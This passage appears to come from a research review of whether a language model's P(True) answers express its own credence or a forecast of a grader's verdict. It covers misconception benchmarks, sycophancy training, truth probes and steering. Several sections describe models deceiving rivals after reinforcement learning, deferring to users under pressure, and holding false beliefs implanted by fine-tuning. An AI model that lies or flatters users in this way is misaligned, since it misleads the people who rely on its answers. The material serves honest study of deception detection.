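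Other attempts to use the method with models have also been disappointing. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that, under their assumptions, majority voting favours the right answer at least as strongly on average. Their version calculates each model's forecast from how often the models' answers coincide, instead of asking the models what others would say. Liu, in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, had four models judge 871 code items and found the method about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting, though its calibration error was lower. These results don't show that a single model lacks separate credences and forecasts, because the method can also fail when no informed minority exists.

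### Repeating a misconception and judging it

The best-known test of whether models repeat popular errors is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. For example, a model asked which fruit Adam and Eve ate may say it was an apple, although the Bible doesn't specify the fruit. Larger models gave more false answers than smaller ones, as one would expect if models learn to continue text and larger models learn the usual continuation better.

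Kadavath and colleagues did not find this effect a year later, when they gave their models the answer options. The difference suggests that a model can write a misconception and still reject it when asked to choose. Asking a model whether a statement is true resembles asking it to choose, so TruthfulQA's early result is poor evidence that P(True) predicts popular opinion.

Goel (2023), in *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, adapted the surprisingly popular idea to a single base model. He scored each possible response r to a question q by

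score = P(r | q) / P(r | "?")

The score divides the response's probability after the question by its probability after a bare question mark, which indicates how common the words are in general. Suppose the question is which Dutch city houses the government. If "Amsterdam" has a probability of 0.30 after the question and 0.010 after the question mark, its score is 30. If "The Hague" has probabilities of 0.20 and 0.001, its score is 200, so it is chosen even though it is less likely as an answer. On TruthfulQA, this scoring method improved accuracy by up to 24 percentage points for models from the GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 families.

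The gain shows that raw text probabilities can hide information the model has about the right answer. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of people's verdicts. The denominator measures how familiar an answer's wording is, not how many people believe it, so a myth phrased in unusual words would get no penalty.

By 2025, some models accepted fewer misconceptions than people did. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that under a neutral prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 22%, and GPT-4o accepted 24%. People accepted 63% in one set of results and 51% in another. These models were clearly not predicting an average person's verdict, though they could have been predicting a psychologist's.

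### The pull of the user's opinion

The same study also varied what the prompt implied about the user. The models accepted the fewest myths when the user was very sceptical, and the most when the user truly believed them. This is easy to explain on the verdict reading, since the user is the person most likely to judge the answer.

But a user's opinion is also evidence, so some movement is compatible with a credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.05 in the three-second myth, and a user chosen at random would assert it with a probability of 0.95 if it were true and 0.60 if it were false. Once the user asserts it, the credence should be

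(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.95) ≈ 0.08

A rise from 0.05 to 0.08 is ordinary updating, but a rise to 0.50 would mean that the model was deferring to the user or greatly overestimating how much the user knows about fish.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried to train this deference away without telling the model which answers were correct. They used the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Prelec had published in 2004. For each true/false question, the model produced a group of responses to a prompt that included the user's view. Each response contained an answer and a forecast of what percentage of the group would answer "true". Its reward had two parts:

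reward = log(actual share of its answer / forecast share of its answer) + accuracy of its own forecast

The forecast share is a geometric mean of the group's forecasts, and the accuracy term is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise. Suppose seven of ten responses answer "false" and three answer "true", and every response forecasts an even split. The first term is then log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for "false" and log(0.3/0.5) = −0.51 for "true". A response therefore scores well by giving an answer that is more common than the group expected.

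After training, the share of answers that flipped under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Removing the forecast term eliminated the benefit. But the Peer Truth Serum, a related rule that uses no forecasts, also worked, and the researchers conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers produces the benefit.

No labeller supplied the rewards, so the improvement can't come from learning a labeller's habits on these questions. Like the gains from honesty training, it suggests that the model had better answers available than the ones it gave under pressure, but it doesn't show that those answers were the model's own beliefs. The theory behind the method assumes that the responses are samples from the model's truthful belief, so it can't settle the question.

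### Mistaking one's own view for someone else's

A model's view of the facts can also affect its account of what somebody thinks. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues studied this with a benchmark called KaBLE, first in *Belief in the Machine* (2024) and then in a longer published paper in 2025. KaBLE tests whether models can distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. If a user believes that the Titanic sank in the Pacific in 2012, the right answer to "Do I believe this?" is yes, although the belief is false. When p was false, models often treated "I believe that p" as an error to correct, but they accepted "James believes that p" more often.

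Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, measured a subtler version of the same failure. They gave people and ten models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thought it was. Seven of the models matched typical human answers better than individual people did. The researchers then used true and false statements drawn from 30 trivia questions. The answer should depend only on the speaker's words, but six of the better models gave ratings averaging 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger gap than people showed. With 400 more statements from school science, the gap was about 6 to 17 points for all but one model.

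This kind of leakage matters for the three-wording test. Suppose a model's credence in the goldfish myth is 0.05 and an unbiased forecast of a random adult's verdict is 0.62. If the forecast moves a fifth of the way towards the credence, it becomes 0.62 − 0.2 × 0.57, or about 0.51. If it moves all the way, the model gives 0.05 to both questions. Matching answers therefore don't show that the answer to the plain query is a forecast. Two answers near 0.05 suggest that the credence has replaced the forecast, while two answers near a survey's figure of about 0.60 suggest that the forecast has replaced the credence.

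More recent evidence comes from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), which uses 480 fictional scenes in which a model speaks as a character who lacks some information in the prompt. In one, the character doesn't understand Spanish but overhears a conversation in Spanish about a hidden mirror. Each scene had a second version with a different hidden fact. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang subtracted the rate at which replies mentioned the fact from the other version. Across 11 open-weight models, replies used information from speech the character couldn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and from speech the character couldn't hear 72 points more often. Most of these models answered correctly when asked directly what the character could perceive.

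Five of the six proprietary models rarely made this mistake. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in the main conditions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the prompt listed only the languages the character knew, and 3 points with more reasoning. The results depended heavily on format. Changing only the layout of the scene data raised the open model Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points, and a combination of four changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21.

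These characters were not grading statements, but forecasting an uninformed grader's verdict also requires setting aside what the grader doesn't know. A researcher who runs the three-wording test should therefore first check whether the model can forecast what people believe on topics where surveys exist. If it can't, a mismatch between its forecast and P(True) is hard to interpret.

### Changing what the model knows about the grader

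A different test keeps the question the same and changes the background information. The researcher tells the model something that bears only on the grader, or only on the fact, and checks which kind of information changes P(True).

Information about the grader alone can change the predicted verdict without changing the credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in the statement "Goldfish remember things for months", and the grader is an answer key that marks 97% of true statements and 3% of false ones as true. The predicted verdict, meaning the probability that the key marks the statement true, is then 0.92. If the prompt adds that a printing fault has swapped "True" and "False" on the key's page about fish, the predicted verdict drops to 0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.05, or about 0.08. The credence stays at 0.95, because the fault is not evidence about goldfish memory.

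Information about the fact alone is harder to arrange. By the earlier formula, if s and f are the chances that the grader marks a true and a false statement true, new evidence changes the two estimates in this proportion:

change in predicted verdict = (s − f) × change in credence

With the accurate key, s − f is 0.94, so the model's credence and its prediction of the grader's verdict would move almost together. The test needs a grader whose marks don't depend on the fact. Suppose a clerk filled in a key by guesswork before an experiment began, marking 30% of the statements true. One of the statements is that a goldfish found its feeding lever after a month away. Without further evidence, the model's credence in that statement is 0.50.

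| Added information | Credence | Predicted mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A lever log shows that the fish found the lever | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| The clerk guessed again and marked 80% true | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.80 |

If P(True) followed the credence column across many such statements, it would be hard to explain as a forecast of this key. No one seems to have published results from this test either. The closest experiment is by Højmark and colleagues, who gave copies of a model opposite documents about what a grader rewards, but they measured the model's actions and not its answers to truth queries.

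One objection is that naming a grader changes the question. A student who hears just before a quiz that the answer key has a misprint may take "Is it true?" to mean "Which answer will be marked correct?" If a model's P(True) falls to 0.08 after it is told about the misprint, it may have reinterpreted the question in the same way. Its answer when no key is mentioned could still be a credence.

Part of the reply is to mention the answer key in every version of the prompt, so that only its accuracy changes, and to add that nobody will score the answer against it. This gives the model less reason to treat the question as a quiz. The model may still not read the question as one about fish, so a P(True) that follows the key remains ambiguous.

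The opposite result is easier to interpret. Suppose P(True) stays at 0.95 after the model is told about the printing fault, but when asked separately, the model gives a probability of 0.08 that the key marks the statement true. The model then takes the fault into account when predicting the key but not when asked what is true. The objection is weak here, because mentioning the key should have made the model more likely to forecast the key's marking.

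As with the bets, a defender of the verdict reading can still reply that P(True) predicts the judgments of the raters from the model's training, whose verdicts don't depend on a misprint in a quiz key. To test this reply, researchers would have to give the model information about those raters through fine-tuning documents, so that the truth query stays the same.

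## Internal signals of truth and of somebody's opinion

A defender of the verdict reading can explain almost any answer a model gives as a prediction of a grader's verdict, so some researchers examine the activations that produce the answer. They mainly use truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those activations to separate true statements from false ones. If a model represents its own estimate of a statement's truth separately from its forecast of what people would say, researchers may be able to find a signal for each and test which one P(True) depends on.

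The search needs statements on which the two signals differ:

| Statement | Is it true? | Would a typical person call it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish live in water | Yes | Yes |
| Goldfish live in trees | No | No |
| Goldfish remember for only three seconds | No | Often yes |
| Goldfish remember things for months | Yes | Often no |

A signal for truth should be high for the statements about water and about months, and a signal for popular opinion should be high for the ones about water and about three seconds. Finding both signals would show only that the model contains both kinds of information. To learn which of them P(True) depends on, a researcher would have to alter one signal, leave the other unchanged, and see whether P(True) changes.

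### Training a probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which revises the activations from the layer before. To train a truth probe, a researcher gives the model many statements labelled true or false and records the activations at one layer, usually for the last token of each statement. In Llama 3.1 8B this gives 4,096 numbers per statement, written h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

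p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to reduce the log loss against the labels. The weights define a direction in activation space. Researchers call it a truth direction if true statements lie towards one end and false statements towards the other.

The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 means the probe separates true from false statements perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. An AUC near 0 means it almost always scores the false statement higher.

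A flexible enough classifier might find a pattern in anything, so Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested four kinds of probe on a version of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. On statements about animals, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58. They all scored 1.0 on the real model, so they were detecting something it had learned in training. But the probes could do just as well if the model had learned only which of these statements people accept, because people are nearly always right about animals.

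### Searching without labels

A probe trained on human labels can learn the labelers' mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tries to avoid this by training a probe without labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a clear yes-or-no question has exactly one right answer. The researcher writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's activations for both. The researcher then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version's activation, and does the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe doesn't simply detect the last word.

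The probe then assigns a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and p⁻ that the "No" version is true. Training minimises

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises it unless at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, for example, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 for both gives 0.25. The final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 here.

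Across ten sets of questions, on subjects from film reviews to common sense, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after a correction for favouring one of the two options, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues counted whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. They also put wrongly answered questions before the real one, to see if the models would continue with wrong answers. Most models were not misled, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. At least in that model, the false text in the prompt made the output less accurate, but the activations still separated right answers from wrong ones.

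However, a probe can also minimize the loss by tracking somebody's opinion. Suppose the prompt mentions that Alice thinks the answer is "No". A probe that assigns 1 to the answer Alice would accept and 0 to the other has p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1, so both terms are zero, whether or not Alice is right. The same holds for any grader who accepts exactly one of the two answers. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) found that, in practice, contrast-consistent search can pick out a character's stated opinion instead of the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, their wording, and that the method then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge.

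This is evidence against the search method more than against the idea that models represent truth. It also shows that a simple probe can find a character's opinion in the activations.

### Truth, association and probability

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported in 2023 that some truth probes failed on negated versions of statements they had classified correctly. They argued that a probe may track a property that usually goes along with truth, such as being widely believed.

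Negation reverses a statement's truth value but leaves nearly all of its words in place. A probe that responded to how often "Paris" and "France" appear together would give a high score to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a pattern of this kind in part of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a probe at each of its 32 layers on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 on, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new affirmative statements, but between layers 4 and 10 they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the probes separated true from false for both kinds of statement. Studies that examined a single layer may therefore have described a pattern that appears only in some layers.

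Whether probes fail on negated statements also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Beating chance is a low bar, but the trend suggests that the failures came partly from the models and not only from the probes.

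A truth probe might instead measure how probable a sentence is as text. In their 2023 work on truth directions, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested this by training a probe to separate probable text from improbable text. That probe did poorly at separating true statements from false ones.

Together these controls count against the view that the signal is only a text statistic, but they do not show whether it tracks truth or somebody's opinion. Someone who believes that Paris is in France will also reject the negation, and people often accept statements that nobody would bother to write. A prediction of what informed people think could therefore pass both tests.

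### Other people's opinions inside the model

Several studies have looked for representations of both the truth and someone's opinion in the same model. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could still recover the right answer from the activations, usually in the middle layers. Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that a model has separate representations of its own belief and of somebody else's.

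In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), models read that a character believes an object to be one colour when it is actually another. The paper attributes the difference between belief and reality to how the model routes information to a shared slot for the colour. When the question specified neither the character's belief nor reality, the models defaulted to the real colour. This is mild evidence against a simple form of the view that the probability predicts a grader's verdict, since the models could have given the character's opinion but didn't do so by default. However, the character had no part in judging the answer.

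In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They collected false beliefs that each figure would have shared with their era, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and paired them with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. A probe trained to tell the two groups apart was right 95.2% of the time. The cosine similarity between this probe's direction and that of an ordinary truth probe was −0.003, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular.

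The truth probe's scores matched this, averaging +0.41 for statements that were true and accepted at the time, −1.10 for false ones that the figure would have believed, and −0.97 for false ones that the figure would have rejected. So the old belief in the aether did not raise the statement's truth score. This is the clearest case so far of separate signals for "true" and "so-and-so would call it true", although the endorsement probe may partly detect old-fashioned ideas rather than anyone's acceptance of them.

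Playing a character also changed what the model wrote much more than it changed the truth signal. With a suitable prompt, the model took on the character's identity in every test. Fine-tuning on examples of the character's speech moved the probe's scores for false beliefs of the character's period only 0.05 of the way from its average for false statements to its average for true ones. When challenged, the fine-tuned model defended these beliefs 14% of the time and true statements from the same period 65% of the time. A different kind of fine-tuning moved the scores further. Training on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, can make a model misbehave much more widely. In a model trained this way, scores for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way towards "true", and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time.

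Sturgeon and colleagues show that the truth signal does not follow what a Victorian would say. It could still follow what a well-informed person today would say, since the researchers used that standard to decide which statements were true.

### Labels that fit both readings

The same difficulty affects almost every supervised probe. People label the training statements, and they choose undisputed ones so that the labels will be right. On those statements, the labels for "true" and "an informed person would call it true" are identical, so a probe can learn either, just as a reporter could be a direct translator or a human simulator.

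Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how badly this can mislead. In a simple game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally but give a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the answer that the game requires are always the same. A probe trained only on conversations with allies therefore receives the same labels whether the researcher is looking for the truth or for the required answer. With rivals the two are opposites, so the AUCs of that single probe must satisfy

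AUC for the required answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

After reinforcement learning, the model Gemma 2 9B lied to rivals in every test. In those conversations, a last-layer probe trained on conversations with allies predicted the required answer with an AUC of 0.994. Its AUC of 0.006 for the true bit therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit perfectly, but they had about twice as many training examples, and they may have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt, as Jayabahu acknowledges.

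Testing a probe on new examples of the same kind doesn't solve this. Jayabahu compared two probes on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that was following instructions to deceive rivals. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies, but when the same conversations were with rivals, their AUCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986.

Labels can also diverge from what the model knows. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". This is false, but a model that has never seen the name Bissau has no view about it. Training on the label "false" then fits the probe to the researchers' knowledge rather than the model's. They also wrote statements about invented places, such as a city of Staakess in Marbate, and found across 16 models that a signal for "neither true nor false" was distinct from the signals for "true"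 and "false". A probe with only two options must classify such statements as true or false, and a score of 0.5 can mean either that the model is unsure or that the probe doesn't work.

Contrast-consistent search avoids human labels, but the signal it finds could still be either truth or somebody's opinion. Training data in which the two disagree would help, provided that truth is settled by something other than opinion. A researcher could train one probe on what lever logs show about particular goldfish and another on what labellers without the logs said about the same fish. The statements should be chosen so that the labellers rejected half of the true ones and accepted half of the false ones. This is Jayabahu's remedy with graders in place of the game's rules. Neither probe could find a truth signal unless the model had access to the evidence.

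Computed facts are another source of labels that don't depend on opinion, since a program can check long calculations that raters would get wrong. But Poulis and colleagues found that probes do worse on harder calculations, where such labels would be most useful. A probe trained on sums with one operation separated right from wrong results well at layer 25, but did worse with two operations and worse still with three. Probes also failed when a statement required counting the cities in a list of more than two. This may be because the activations for true and false examples of the harder tasks overlapped heavily.

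A third design changes what the model has learned but not the probe's training data. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false claims in models, for instance by fine-tuning them on documents that treated the claims as true, and then applied probes trained on ordinary general knowledge. In the activations, the implanted falsehoods came to resemble known truths more than known falsehoods. People would mark these claims false, so a probe trained on human labels doesn't have to reproduce human verdicts. But reading many articles that assert a claim gives a model reason both to believe it and to expect that other people do. Documents in which careful measurements contradict a belief that everyone shares would separate the two.

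### What the truth query adds

A probe trained on bare statements may not read the signal that P(True) depends on. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. Differently worded questions about correctness gave directions close to one another, and replacing the colon at the end of the prompt with a full stop made little difference in the layers that mattered. So asking for a judgement changes the model's internal state fairly consistently.

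That would make sense if the question made the model forecast an assessor's verdict, but also if it made the model retrieve its own view to report it. The retrieved signal seems to be more general than the one present during reading. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to facts about cities when no question was asked, but they reached an average AUC of 0.96 when a question was asked.

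Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for the origins of a model's judgement of its own answer in activations from the end of the answer, before the model was asked to judge it. Four models of up to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and film actors. Lu then asked each model, in a separate prompt, whether it believed its answer was correct. Lu compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", a form of P(True), and kept only cases where the model was at least 70% confident either way.

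Correct answers are mostly ones that the model endorses, so Lu focused on the exceptions: correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Let o be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let s be +1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. Suppose correctness and endorsement contribute o·a and s·b to the activations, where a and b are directions. A probe built from the difference between endorsed correct answers and rejected wrong ones points along 2(a + b). It therefore scores the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected correct ones by

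2(a + b) · (b − a) − 2(a + b) · (a − b) = 4(|b|² − |a|²)

which is positive if endorsement leaves the stronger trace. After the early layers, Lu found that it usually did. Even a direction fitted only to correctness labels ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher in all eight tests in which Lu moved it from one subject to the other. A direction for endorsement transferred between the subjects and to two benchmarks, while a direction for correctness did not.

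Many supposed truth probes may therefore be measuring an early form of P(True). The judgement is already present when the model finishes its answer, as one would expect if the model forms a view and then reports it. But Lu's exceptions show only that the model's judgement can differ from the fact. They don't show whether that judgement is the model's own view or a forecast of the grader's verdict, because a model that is mistaken about which actor played a part will also predict that an answer key agrees with it.

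Misconceptions might better separate truth from opinion, and on them P(True) and the probes disagree sharply. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that on TruthfulQA, P(True) from Qwen2 7B had an AUC of 0.48, while a simple supervised classifier of the model's activations reached 0.93. On three more ordinary question sets, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 and the classifier did about equally well. The paper attributes the gap on TruthfulQA to the model confidently asserting the misconceptions, so that its output reflects what it believes rather than what is correct. On the verdict reading, P(True) follows popular opinion even though the model also represents the truth.

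However, the classifier was trained on labels, so it may have learned how false answers to this kind of question tend to look. Lu's directions came from mathematics and films and were not fitted to TruthfulQA, and they followed the model's own judgement on that benchmark as well. This makes it less likely that such small models have a readily available truth signal.

### Changing the signal

Correlations can't show that a model uses a signal when it answers, so Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, altered the activations while models answered "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. They searched for directions that would turn "No" into "Yes" when added to the activations for a false statement, and "Yes" into "No" when removed from those for a true one. In five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, a single direction was enough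 to switch at least 98.6% of the truthful answers. The interventions worked best between about 60% and 75% of the way through the layers.

So researchers can control something very close to P(True) through one direction. What the direction represents is less certain, because Yu and colleagues chose it for its effect on the answer, and a direction that meant "say yes" would have the same effect. They penalised changes to the models' responses to unrelated instructions, but such instructions seldom call for a yes or no. A better check would be to ask "Is this statement false?" Adding a truth direction should then make "No" more likely, whereas a "say yes" direction would still produce "Yes". However, a direction that represented whether people would accept the statement would also pass this check.

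Jayabahu's experiments suggest that the best measure of truth may not be what drives the answer. In Gemma 2 9B after reinforcement learning, pushing the activations along the direction from the more reliable probe made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. In a version that was only instructed to deceive, the same kind of push varied the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% when the secret bit was 1. Pushing along the direction from the ally-trained probe, which can't distinguish the truth from the required answer, varied that share between 16% and 93%. These pushes were the same for every conversation, so they may have favoured one answer in general.

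None of these interventions varied an opinion signal while holding a truth signal fixed. The endorsement direction that Sturgeon and colleagues found is a possible starting point, because it is almost perpendicular to their truth direction. Adding each direction separately during a truth query would show which one changes P(True), at least for past opinions. To test the opinions of present-day graders, a researcher would first need a direction trained on statements those graders get wrong.
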